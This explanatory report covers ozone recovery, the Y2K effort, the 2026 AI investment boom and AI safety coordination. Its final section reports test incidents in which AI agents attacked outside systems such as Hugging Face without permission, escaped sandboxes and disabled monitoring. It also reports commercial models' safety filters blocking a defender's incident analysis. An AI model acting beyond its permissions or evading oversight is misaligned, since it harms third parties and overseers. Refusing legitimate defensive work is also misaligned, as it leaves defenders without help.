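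Members have still not filled those gaps. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, they discussed new stations, particularly in the global South, but could not agree on how host countries would operate them. They also discussed HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas whose measured emissions exceed what countries report. They asked for more scientific analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reported a warning from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery was disappearing.

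### Is the ozone layer recovering?

Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen by about a third relative to their level before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

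The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the trend. In 2025 the hole was one of the smallest in decades, and its greatest loss of ozone was more than a quarter below the 1990–2010 average, according to WMO (2026). In 2026 it was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, because unusually strong winds around Antarctica trapped the cold air in which chlorine destroys ozone. NOAA (2026) quotes a scientist's estimate that the hole, which averaged 9.6 million square miles, would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their peak.

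A larger threat to the recovery is that the treaty does not limit ozone-depleting substances used as *feedstocks*, the raw materials for other chemicals. The negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent of this material would escape into the air and that its use would decline. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that about 3.6 percent escapes and that feedstock use grew by 163 percent from 2000 to 2024. They estimate that leaks at current rates will delay recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years, until around 2073 (Down To Earth, *Repair delayed*, 2026). That implies recovery in about 2066 without the leaks. The 2022 assessment gave 2040, so the two studies evidently measure recovery differently, and the seven-year delay is a better guide to the damage than the 33 years between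 2040 and 2073.

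## The Year 2000 computer problem: preparing for a worldwide software failure

Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol lost trade, but no treaty obliged anyone to deal with the Year 2000 computer problem, also called Y2K or the millennium bug. Governments and firms still spent at least $200 billion on it. When the date changed, hardly anything important failed. Engineers and economists still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or little would have gone wrong without them.

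### How two missing digits could stop a machine

In the 1960s computer memory was so expensive that programmers stored years as two digits, and the habit outlived the shortage. A program that stores a birth year as 65 can work out a person's age in 1999 by subtracting 65 from 99. In 2000 it subtracts 65 from 00 and gets −65. It may then stop, or carry on with a wrong age. Other programs would sort January 2000 ahead of December 1999, or reject a bank card that expired in "00". Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, reportedly told Congress in 1998 that he had once written such programs himself and never expected them to last more than a few years, as Thomas (2017) recounts in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*

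Date errors could also stop machinery. On 31 December 1996, the last day of a leap year, the control system of an aluminium plant subtracted 366 from 366 and got zero, a result its programmers had not allowed for. The plant shut down at once, damaging equipment. Its engineers warned a sister plant in Tasmania, where staff overrode the same software in time.

Power companies and telephone networks depended on each other, and banks needed both. A bank whose own programs worked could still have its records corrupted by wrong dates from another bank. Duplicate equipment offered little protection, because the backup often had the same fault and would fail at the same time. Thousands of unrelated systems might have failed on the same day, before any cascade began, whereas in Gai and Kapadia's banking model the trouble spreads from a single failed bank. In 1998 the economist Ed Yardeni put the risk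 of a global recession at 40 percent, according to Retro Report's *From Y2K to 2038*.

### From the computer room to the boardroom

Programmers had known about the fault for years, and it caused errors well before 2000. In the late 1980s the British chain Marks and Spencer reportedly rejected a delivery of tinned meat because its computer read an expiry date in 2000 as 1900. In 1992 a 104-year-old American woman received an invitation to join a class of four-year-olds.

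Few senior managers took an interest. In a British survey of 535 organisations in May 1995, 70 percent of computer managers were fully aware of the problem, compared with 15 percent of senior managers. Only 8 percent of the organisations had carried out a full audit. Part of the reason was that the warning was not passed on, as later happened at the IMF before the 2008 crisis. In February 1999, the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem complained in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* that company boards still thought the matter too technical to need their attention.

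Outside pressure did more than programmers' warnings to get organisations to act. By 1997 most audit firms had told clients that they could not approve their accounts without assurances about essential systems. Visa found that a tenth of card terminals could not handle cards expiring after 1999, and prepared monthly fines for banks that failed to fix the problem. Two senators had been questioning US bank supervisors since February 1997, and the supervisors gave banks until 30 June 1999 to finish testing their most important systems. Financial regulators from many countries worked together through a Joint Year 2000 Council.

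The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, required listed companies to disclose how ready they were. Most disclosed very little, and the Senate committee found that they feared lawsuits and losing ground to competitors. Like a government that finds a cluster of unexplained deaths, they could lose by reporting what they knew. In October 1998 Congress made disclosure less risky by limiting companies' liability for Y2K information they gave in good faith. A second law, in July 1999, was meant to discourage frivolous lawsuits and get companies to fix faults instead of suing one another.

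### Coordinating 170 countries

About 120 countries sent delegates to a UN meeting on Y2K in December 1998. John Koskinen, who led the US government's programme, said that probably half of them weren't sure why they were there. More than 170 countries came to the second meeting in June 1999, and by then nearly all had begun a serious national effort, according to the Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000).

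The International Y2K Cooperation Center opened under UN auspices in February 1999. The World Bank funded it and several governments contributed in kind, but it belonged to neither the Bank nor the UN and had no power over any country. It worked through the national Y2K coordinators of more than 170 countries, sending them bulletins about every ten days on what had worked elsewhere and holding regional conferences. Richer countries also gave poorer ones more than $100 million for Y2K projects, and the World Bank lent another $169 million.

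For the date change, 159 countries joined the center's Global Status Watch. Coordinators reported in a standard format, and a website used colours to show the condition of each country's main services. *Website to detail world's progress into Year 2000* explained beforehand that New Zealand, 13 hours ahead of Greenwich, would be the first industrialised country to enter 2000, so any failures there could serve as a warning to the others.

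The system relied on countries to report on themselves, with mixed results. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) found that national coordinators had almost always predicted the outcome better than outsiders, who suspected them of hiding problems. The US State Department, for example, had thought that half of the 161 countries it examined faced a medium-to-high risk of failures in telecommunications, energy or transport (Howard, *World Bank, US State Dept. Warn Of Big Y2K Crisis*). But coordinators were less forthcoming afterwards. On the center's website, 32 countries, including Australia, Britain and Germany, reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries.

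### What it cost and what failed

Estimates of the cost vary widely:

| Source of estimate | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | $100 billion | |
| John Koskinen | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| International Data Corporation | $134 billion | $320 billion |
| Gartner, a consultancy | $150–225 billion | |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | | $500 billion |

In the US Department of State's interview *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), Koskinen said he got his figure by doubling the Commerce Department's estimate, because he thought the United States had spent close to half of the world total.

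Most of the failures in January 2000 were small. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down. A bank's computer fault delayed $50 million in Medicare payments by a day, and a video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for renting a film for 100 years. A faulty Y2K repair prevented the Pentagon from processing satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. Accounts of failures at nuclear plants differ. Thomas lists 15 reactor shutdowns in four countries, whereas the Senate committee found only minor faults outside the safety systems at seven American plants, and a failure in Ukraine that cut power generation by 45 percent.

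The most harmful known failure affected screening for Down's syndrome. From January 2000, a laboratory program in nine British hospitals miscalculated pregnant women's ages, and more than 150 women received wrong results. Some women with high-risk pregnancies were told they needed no further tests. The failure was also one of the hardest to detect, and it came to light only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

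### Was the money wasted?

Quiggin (2004) argues in *The Y2K scare* that most of the work to prevent Y2K failures was unnecessary. Quiggin, an Australian economist who had been a public sceptic before 2000, would have repaired a few critical systems in advance and fixed everything else when it failed. He notes that Italy, whose official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and eastern Europe, which did very little, had no serious trouble. Neither did the many small businesses that were unprepared.

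Quiggin also thinks the evidence was available in time. Gartner had estimated that 35 percent of Y2K failures would happen during 1999, which left about twice as many for 2000. No critical system was known to have failed in 1999, so his best estimate for 2000 was also zero. This goes a little too far, because firms probably started by repairing the systems that would fail earliest, such as those handling expiry dates. A quiet 1999 was therefore weaker evidence about the systems they had not yet reached.

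Italy also worked on the problem. Thomas quotes figures that put its spending in 1999 at $2.5 billion, or $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. The true gap was probably larger, because the United States had spent most of its money before 1999. But late starters also paid less for the same work. Repairing a line of code cost $1–2 in 1996 and a few cents by the end, once programmers had good automated tools. Engineers spent about a year testing lifts before they concluded that lifts were safe, and a country that started late could skip those tests. Software suppliers had often fixed their products already, and multinational companies repaired their plants wherever they operated. Many countries made hurried repairs in the last two months of 1999, or set their computers' clocks back, which only postponed the problem.

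Quiggin asks why Australia could not have waited and copied others, as Italy did. It probably could have for minor systems, but somebody had to go first, and Koskinen said the big banks, with millions of lines of code to check, would never have finished if they had waited until early 1999. Knowing which machines are safe is close to a best-shot good, since the early starters paid for the tests and everyone else could use the results.

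Tests are better evidence of the danger than the small number of failures in January 2000, because they show what unrepaired systems would have done. When a Swedish nuclear plant set its computers forward to 1 January 2000, they shut down the reactor. In a similar test at a Chrysler factory, the security system would not let anyone in or out. But in many systems such faults were rare. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates, of which about three had a fault. If each test had cost $200, Kraft would have paid about $55,000 for every fault it found. Spending that much makes sense if a fault could make food unsafe, but not if it would only print the wrong date on a fax.

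Defenders also argue that companies do not waste money. Stephen Horn, who led the House of Representatives' oversight of the federal effort, said that boards of directors would not have allowed it, according to Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000). Quiggin replies that managors could expect blame and perhaps a lawsuit if they skipped a repair and something failed, but nobody would blame them for spending too much. Koskinen came close to agreeing when he said that no manager could excuse a major failure by pointing to the money saved.

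The two sides are closer than they sound. Quiggin never objected to repairing critical systems, and in *Y2K*, a blog post written 25 years after the event, he accepts that the repairs were a success for large organisations with date-dependent systems. He calls it overkill to check whether microwave ovens were compliant. But fixing things when they fail works only if somebody notices the failure, and for months nobody noticed the errors in the Down's syndrome tests. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, and its government's report on the results was 17 pages long. Much of the work on large systems was clearly worth doing and much of the work on small ones was not, but no one has worked out how the total divides between them.

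### Why success can look like a false alarm

The *preparedness paradox* is that successful prevention looks like a false alarm, because nothing happens whether people removed a real danger in time or the danger was never real.

Suppose that in 1999 someone sees a 50 percent chance that unrepaired computers would cause a disaster, and a 90 percent chance that the repairs would prevent it. After a quiet January, the probability that the danger was real is

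(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47 percent.

The lack of serious failures should therefore barely change this person's mind. What happened in places that made few repairs is much more informative, which is why so much of the dispute is about Italy.

In 2000, a survey of 1,750 computer professionals and consumers found that 63 percent thought Y2K had been mostly hype. Thomas complains that people now cite Y2K as a reason to ignore expert warnings about climate change.

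The institutions did not last long. The White House budget office closed the $50 million American centre that had collected reports during the date change, and decided against using it for cybersecurity. Its director, Peter Kind, called this a missed "golden opportunity" (Dorobek 2000, *Y2K center director laments what might have been*). The Cooperation Center was due to disband on 1 March 2000, although the Senate committee thought a similar body could be useful for later computer problems. These closures are weak evidence that success had undermined support, because governments had set up both centres for a single event. Events in early 2020 are better evidence that an apparent false alarm can do harm, because governments remembered the mild influenza pandemic of 2009 and waited.

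Y2K may also have made programmers more careful. Many older systems track time as a count of seconds, which will reach the largest value they can store in January 2038. The Senate committee expected this to cause less trouble, partly because Y2K had made people aware of such dates.

### Why people acted this time

The Year 2000 problem had a known deadline, unlike the next pandemic or a serious AI accident. The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* reports that the Australian Treasury pointed out at the time that knowing the date gave firms a chance to plan alternatives. The deadline also meant that managers could not keep postponing the work. The cause was known too, and engineers could test for failures by setting a computer's clock forward.

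Incentives probably mattered more. A bank that skipped its repairs risked losing its own records, so it would have borne a large share of the damage it caused. Firms that skipped repairs saved some money but gained little advantage over their competitors, because large companies were checking whether their suppliers were ready. Most firms therefore had good reason to pay for repairs whatever others did, and governments did not need trade penalties like those in the ozone treaty.

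This worked less well for electricity and telephones, where a long failure would cost customers far more than it cost the company. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, published six weeks before the date change, warned of such spillovers. It credited public scrutiny with getting firms to spend more on repairs than they otherwise would have. Late starters did free ride on the tools and tests that others had paid for, but this did not stop the early starters, who had too much to lose by waiting.

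## The AI investment boom of 2026 and how a reversal could spread

Firms that repaired their computers before 2000 were mostly protecting themselves. The companies building AI data centres also have a lot of their own money at stake, but they have borrowed heavily, so lenders and investors around the world could also lose money if these companies fail. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, wrote in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026) that AI investment will probably exceed the sums that built the railways, the electricity grid and the internet. *Economists Horrified by What AI Industry Has Done to Global Economy* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that she told central bankers and finance officials in November that the world economy was "standing on one leg, on the AI leg".

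### Who is building, and with whose money

Most of the spending comes from *hyperscalers*, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run the largest cloud-computing networks. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* that estimates of AI-related spending range from 1.8 to 5 percent of US GDP, depending on which spending is included.

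The hyperscalers increasingly pay for this with debt. Two years ago they issued less than 1 percent of new investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider fairly safe. By October 2026 their share was 10 percent and still growing, according to Georgieva.

Cloud companies also invest in the AI developers that rent their data centres. Suppose a cloud company puts $10 billion into a developer, which spends all of it on the cloud company's computers. The cloud company reports $10 billion in sales, although no outside customer has paid anything. This works if the developer later earns enough from its own customers to pay its bills. If it doesn't, the cloud company loses its investment and a large customer at the same time, and it may still owe money on the data centre it built for that customer. The IMF estimates this circular financing at more than $1 trillion, about two-thirds of it debt,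 according to Wilkins.

### From a data centre to a foreign pension fund

A reversal could start with disappointing earnings. Share prices would fall, and AI companies would pay more to borrow or renew loans. Stefano Scarpetta, the OECD's chief economist, warned in December that this could cause defaults and spread to investors who had borrowed to buy shares, to private credit (loans from investment funds rather than banks), and to banks. He also called the links between AI and the financial system increasingly complex and often opaque, according to 东方财富网's *经合组织上调今明两年全球增长预期 同时警告AI循环融资或将考验经济韧性* (2026), a Chinese report on the OECD's outlook.

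The lenders' security may also lose value quickly. The OECD found that the computing power a dollar buys from the best AI chips has grown by 49 percent a year, as reported by 冯 (2026), in *全球经济面临哪些AI风险？*, an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of chips, borrows two-thirds of the price and repays the loan in equal instalments over six years. If the trend continues, nobody should pay more for the used chips than the same computing power would cost new:

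| Years after purchase | Cost of the same computing power, new | Loan still outstanding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.0 billion | $6.7 billion |
| 1 | $6.7 billion | $5.6 billion |
| 2 | $4.5 billion | $4.4 billion |
| 3 | $3.0 billion | $3.3 billion |
| 4 | $2.0 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 5 | $1.4 billion | $1.1 billion |

If the borrower failed after three or four years, the lender could not recover its money by selling the chips. This matters most for a company that only rents out chips, because a hyperscaler can repay its loans from its other businesses. A whole data centre should also hold its value better than its chips. According to preliminary OECD evidence, the quality-adjusted cost of AI data-centre infrastructure has fallen by only 20 percent since 2023.

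Foreign investors own many AI shares and bonds, so they would lose money too. A pension fund in another country with 30 percent of its money in US shares would lose 6 percent of its value if those shares fell by 20 percent. Lenders that had lost money would probably also charge higher interest to borrowers who have nothing to do with AI. Asian countries that supply the hardware would lose orders.

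How far a crash would spread depends heavily on how much investors have borrowed, because each default can cause the next, as in Gai and Kapadia's banking model. Shareholders who have not borrowed can lose money without defaulting on anyone. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, warned in August of rising leverage, including among small investors, and wrote that it "can also intensify declines" (Randall, 2026, *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*).

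### How much a crash might cost

Two organisations published estimates in December 2026:

| | OECD | Bloomberg |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Energy stays expensive, share prices fall and investors demand more for taking risks | US shares fall 20%, uncertainty jumps, risky borrowers pay more and data-centre investment pauses |
| Effect on the world economy | Growth 0.7 points lower in 2027 and 0.6 points lower in 2028 | GDP 1.3% lower in the first year, a loss of about $1.6 trillion |
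| Effect on the United States | Not reported | Growth almost stops |

In the OECD's scenario, reported in The News International's *OECD flags two major threats to the world's economy* (2026), world output would be about 1.3 percent below its expected level by the end of 2028. Bloomberg's scenario, reported in the Yicai article, has a loss of that size within a year, without any energy shock. The pause in data-centre building may explain the difference, but the two organisations also use different models. The OECD's 0.7-point figure reflects both the fall in share prices and expensive energy, so it is not an estimate of the effect of an AI crash alone.

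Neither scenario is as bad as 2009, when the world economy shrank. The OECD expects growth of 3.3 percent in 2027, which would fall to 2.6 percent in its gloomy case. The title of Landymore (2026), *IMF Warns That AI Bubble Could Take Down the Entire World Economy*, suggests something far worse. But Ana Galvao, the Bloomberg analyst who described the scenario, said the losses could be larger if banks could no longer work normally, as happened in 2008. Both estimates assume a crash and don't give the probability of one.

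### Shortages of parts

A crash may never come, but the boom has already made some goods scarcer and more expensive. The OECD found that AI investment has increased demand since 2024 for specialised computer components, energy equipment and building materials, whose makers cannot quickly produce more. 冯 reports that this has caused bottlenecks and raised the prices of several key products. It has also increased the profits and share prices of a few producers, and affected growth in the countries that export AI hardware.

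The AI investment boom can affect countries that have no AI industry. A power company that wants the same equipment as a data centre may have to pay more or wait longer. People buying phones and laptops can face the same competition, because those devices and data centres both need memory chips.

High prices give manufacturers a reason to build more factories. Sterman named electronic components as a market where firms might overbuild, much like the players in his beer game. If AI companies cut their orders just as new factories opened, other buyers would get cheap parts, but the countries that make them would have a slump.

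### Jobs at home and abroad

In August 2026 more than 200 economists and AI experts warned that within a decade AI could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab organised their statement. *AI带来的最大风险，200位AI专家及经济学家联名警告* (潘, 2026) reports that the signatories include 16 Nobel laureates in economics, among them Ben Bernanke, Joseph Stiglitz and Paul Krugman, as well as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and people from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

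They say large-scale job losses are a real risk, and that relying on markets to manage the adjustment could leave many ordinary workers behind. They want governments to give companies reasons to develop AI that helps workers rather than replacing them, set rules for its use, and prepare training, schools and social insurance for the change.

There is little sign of mass job losses so far. In December the OECD found no evidence that AI had reduced overall employment, according to Xinhua, and Georgieva sees no apparent effect on the job market as a whole. But IMF research on Asia and the Pacific found that employers' demand for workers had fallen by about 10 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, while their demand for people who can use AI had grown.

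The IMF also estimates that 40 percent of jobs worldwide, and 60 percent in rich countries, are exposed to AI, meaning that AI could affect their tasks. Workers in these jobs may become more productive, change roles or lose their jobs, so the estimate is not a forecast of unemployment.

Countries that sell outsourced services, such as India and the Philippines, could lose jobs because of decisions made in other countries. If a British company replaces a call centre in Manila with AI, the company and its customers save money, while the Philippines loses wages and tax revenue. Unlike with pollution, part of the money lost in one country is saved in another, and the world as a whole may gain. But Britain has no duty to retrain the workers in Manila, and none of the economists' three requests, as 潘 reports them, would make it do so.

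India's national growth figures do not yet show such damage. In December the OECD raised its forecast for India's growth by 0.4 percentage points, to 7.5 percent for the fiscal year ending in March 2027. But national growth is weak evidence about outsourcing, since the industry could shrink while the rest of a large economy grows. The IMF's latest outlook also found a gap opening between the economies that benefit most from AI and those with little involvement in it, and Georgieva notes that rich countries are three times better equipped with digital infrastructure than low-income ones.

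### The Financial Stability Board's warning about cyberattacks

In his August letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, however, Bailey called cyber risk from frontier AI (the most capable models) the "most immediate concern" facing the global financial system. The letter followed several tests in which AI agents had targeted outside computer systems without permission.

AI can find software flaws quickly and cheaply, which helps both attackers and defenders. Attackers can break into a bank's systems if they exploit a flaw before the bank has installed the fix. Many banks also depend on the same few technology suppliers, so a single flaw could stop several banks at once. As with the Year 2000 problem, a backup that runs the same faulty software offers little protection. Bailey asked banks and their suppliers to prepare for simultaneous failures and to be able to rebuild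 their systems from "bare metal", meaning machines with no software installed.

Britain's 2026 National Risk Register describes a worst case in which attackers overwrite the data on financial companies' hard drives. Restoring the systems could take years, and customers who no longer trusted their account balances might rush to withdraw their money. When Bailey's letter came out, however, nobody had yet seen attackers widely exploit the many flaws that companies had recently disclosed.

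The most immediate risk is not necessarily the most expensive. The OECD estimates that one serious AI failure or AI-driven attack would cost the United States between $11 billion and $85 billion. The low estimate is about twice the cost of the worldwide computer outage in July 2024, which was about $5.4 billion, and the high estimate is about a twentieth of the loss in Bloomberg's crash scenario. The OECD's range may leave out the worst effects. After some past cyberattacks, customers withdrew deposits and banks lent less, and the OECD says it is unclear whether AI incidents would lead to the same reactions. A bad incident could also set off the financial crash, because investors might lose confidence in the companies that built the models.

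### The case that the boom is sound

The AI boom is paying for equipment that people can use even if its owners go bankrupt. Georgieva thinks AI could add about half a percentage point a year to world growth over the next decade. World output is a little over $120 trillion a year, so that would add about $0.6 trillion in the first year. After ten years, output would be about 5 percent higher than otherwise, or $6 trillion a year at the current size of the world economy. Even a tenth of that gain could repay the world for a few trillion dollars of data centres within a decade or so.

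Other evidence supports this view. Data-centre costs have fallen after adjusting for quality, so AI companies are getting more for their money despite shortages of parts. The largest borrowers have profitable businesses outside AI. Lenders also seem more alert than before 2008, since the cost of insuring against a default by the big American AI companies has risen relative to the cost for other investment-grade borrowers. AI investment also helped the world economy through the closure of the Strait of Hormuz.

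Most of the productivity gains promised from AI have yet to appear. The OECD estimates that AI could raise annual productivity growth by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points if people use it more widely and intensively. Less than 10 percent of people use it every day, and most firms that have adopted it have not reorganised their work around it. Use could still grow, but companies have to repay their loans on a fixed schedule even if their customers are slow to learn to use AI.

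The world can also gain from a boom that loses investors money. If several companies build similar models and compete on price, their users get most of the benefit. Shareholders and lenders may then never get their money back. So a large rise in productivity would not rule out a crash.

### Have the warnings changed anything?

In 2007 the IMF's public statements were mostly reassuring, but this time it has named the likely causes of a crash and said how the losses could cross borders. The OECD (2025) had already warned in December that disappointing returns on AI investment could cause a sharp fall in markets. Wilkins (2026) reports that economists at the European Central Bank published their own warning in August. If a crash comes, it will be hard to blame a failure to see the danger, although Scarpetta's remark about opaque links suggests that nobody knows exactly who would bear the losses.

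It is much harder to find a government or company that has changed course because of these warnings. A year after its first warning, the OECD said the risks around AI companies had increased. Georgieva reports that regulators have stepped up international coordination, and the Financial Stability Board is studying how banks can safely use frontier models for defence. These steps are useful but don't limit anyone's borrowing. Bailey also wrote that many countries still had no safeguards for developing and releasing advanced models. Investors have reacted more visibly by charging more for default insurance, but they may have been responding to the companies' accounts rather than to the IMF.

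Georgieva says supervisors already have suitable tools, including rules on how much capital banks must hold and limits on how much they may lend to closely linked borrowers. The share model only partly explains why a government might hesitate to use them. Foreign investors would bear some of the losses from a crash, but in Bloomberg's scenario American growth almost stops, so the United States has a strong interest in preventing one. Timing may matter more, because tighter lending rules would slow investment at once, while the crash they guard against may come years later or never. A company that cut investment alone would face a similar problem, because it would fall behind its rivals for as long as the boom lasted.

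## AI safety in 2026: company and national rules for harms that cross borders

Companies that borrowed for the AI boom will be among the first to lose money if it ends in a crash, but an unsafe AI model can do most of its harm to people who have no stake in the company that built it. In 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute acted on outside organisations' computer systems without permission. California has a law on this kind of model, but the law did not require OpenAI to report the best-known case.

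### Shared research and careless releases

Safety research is close to a best-shot good. If one developer finds a reliable way to stop models from deceiving their users and publishes it, all the others can use it. Preventing a dangerous release is closer to a weakest-link good, because it depends on the least careful developer able to build a dangerous model.

Suppose ten companies can each build an AI model capable of causing harm across borders. In a given year, nine of them each have a 99.9 percent chance of avoiding a dangerous release, and the tenth has a 90 percent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that all ten avoid one is about 89 percent. Making the nine careful companies perfect would raise this only to 90 percent, while bringing the tenth up to 99 percent would raise it to 98 percent. A careful company might therefore reduce the overall risk more by helping its most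 careless rival than by improving its own precautions, but it has little commercial reason to help.

Neither label fits perfectly. Published research has no effect until other developers spend money and computing time applying it. A careless release does less damage if banks and hospitals have good defences, so the damage doesn't depend only on the weakest developer.

### A race in which caution costs speed

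*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to study how competition affects safety. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

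A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks losing the race is as bad as a disaster. When μ is small, teams differ little in capability, so skipping safety gives a large advantage.

Take two developers with μ = 1 and *e* = 1, and suppose neither knows how capable either of them is. If both choose the same safety level, each wins half the time. Now one of them lowers its safety by 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by about 0.01, and winning is worth *s*, so it gains 0.01 × *s*. But in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, a disaster is now 0.01 more likely, which costs it 0.005. The cut pays as long as

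0.01 × *s* > 0.005, or *s* > 0.5.

Both developers therefore keep cutting safety until *s* = 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Each then has a 25 percent chance of winning with an AI that works. If both had chosen full safety, each would have had a 50 percent chance, so the race leaves them worse off even by their own standards.

With *n* teams, the same reasoning gives *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1. The model has other formulas for teams that know more about one another. They give these probabilities of disaster:

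| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers, μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five developers instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Capability matters twice as much (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half the enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Danger usually rises with the number of competitors and the reward for skipping safety. More surprisingly, it also rises when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that learns it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. AI developers now publish test scores with most new models, which puts them nearer the last column than the first.

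The rule about competitors has an exception. Adding teams lowers the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that had no need to gamble.

The percentages are not forecasts, because the model has only one race with one winner, and nobody learns from smaller accidents. It also includes only the teams' own gains and losses, so the disaster could harm billions of other people without changing any team's choice. This is an extreme case of the share model.

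### Three sets of incidents in 2026

The real incidents were much smaller than the disaster in that model. They also happened during testing, before anyone had won anything.

| Who ran the test | Known to be affected | Who detected it | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and four accounts on other services | Hugging Face | Hugging Face: three days after the attack ended. OpenAI: five days after that |
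| Anthropic | Three organisations | Anthropic | Six days after Anthropic found the incidents, but at least three months after the earliest one |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Outside people and organisations, including an open-source software project | A maintainer of the project blocked the most serious attempt | The week after Anthropic's |

The attack on Hugging Face took place between 9 and 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with its public models. The company had already gone to the police. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face did not know who was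 responsible until OpenAI came forward. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the agents had apparently been active on the internet for several days before anyone stopped them.

OpenAI (2026) said that its own security team had also noticed unusual activity. The company later found the four affected accounts on other services, and a few more from other tests. It shut down the unreleased model involved and accepted slower research while it tightened its controls.

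OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, found the three incidents by the next day, and notified the organisations involved on 27 July. It managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a much larger search brought the total to four incidents.

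The AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of its 122 test runs, 17 by an Anthropic model and two by an OpenAI model. The institute contained the incident about an hour after discovering it. According to The Record, the software project's maintainers had no connection to the test. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the institute knew of no real-world harm.

The harm to Anthropic's victims at first went unnoticed, and only Anthropic had the records that could reveal it. One company's openness uncovered harm that another had missed for months. But openness can also expose a company to legal action. In August, a group of state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI, and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face hack, seeking court-ordered changes. Boone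 (2026) reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's own later publications, including an admission that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring.

A developer deciding whether to publish such findings is much like a government deciding whether to report a cluster of unexplained deaths. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed failures of this kind. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies may have had such failures without disclosing them.

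### What company safety policies leave out

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) compares AI companies' plans for dealing with dangerous models with the arrangements for nuclear accidents, pandemics and failures of critical infrastructure. The paper argues from the policies themselves and uses no dataset.

Mengesha praises Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for setting capability thresholds that trigger stricter safeguards, naming who decides, and promising to hold back a model that lacks the required protection. But these policies deal almost entirely with prevention, and even very reliable prevention will sometimes fail. Nuclear regulators have a standard scale for describing accidents, and health ministries have deadlines for reporting outbreaks, but AI developers have no common vocabulary for a failure that spreads from one field to another, such as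 a cyberattack that disables safety systems in a biology laboratory. They also have no agreed way to escalate a warning, and don't know what other developers, cloud companies or governments would do if they received one.

Mengesha blames incentives for this, because preparing for failure benefits everyone, while the burden falls on whoever slows development or pays to keep staff and equipment on standby.

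The attack on Hugging Face fits this account fairly well. When the company's security team tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the work, so the team had to use an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to less restricted models only afterwards. An emergency procedure agreed in advance could have provided that access on the first day.

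Mengesha proposes a registry in which developers, infrastructure operators and public agencies would file their plans for various emergencies. To support this, the paper cites Barrett and Dannenberg's threshold experiment and attributes the collapse of cooperation to players' uncertainty about how others would respond. That explanation isn't quite right, because the players had announced their plans but keeping to them wasn't in their interest.

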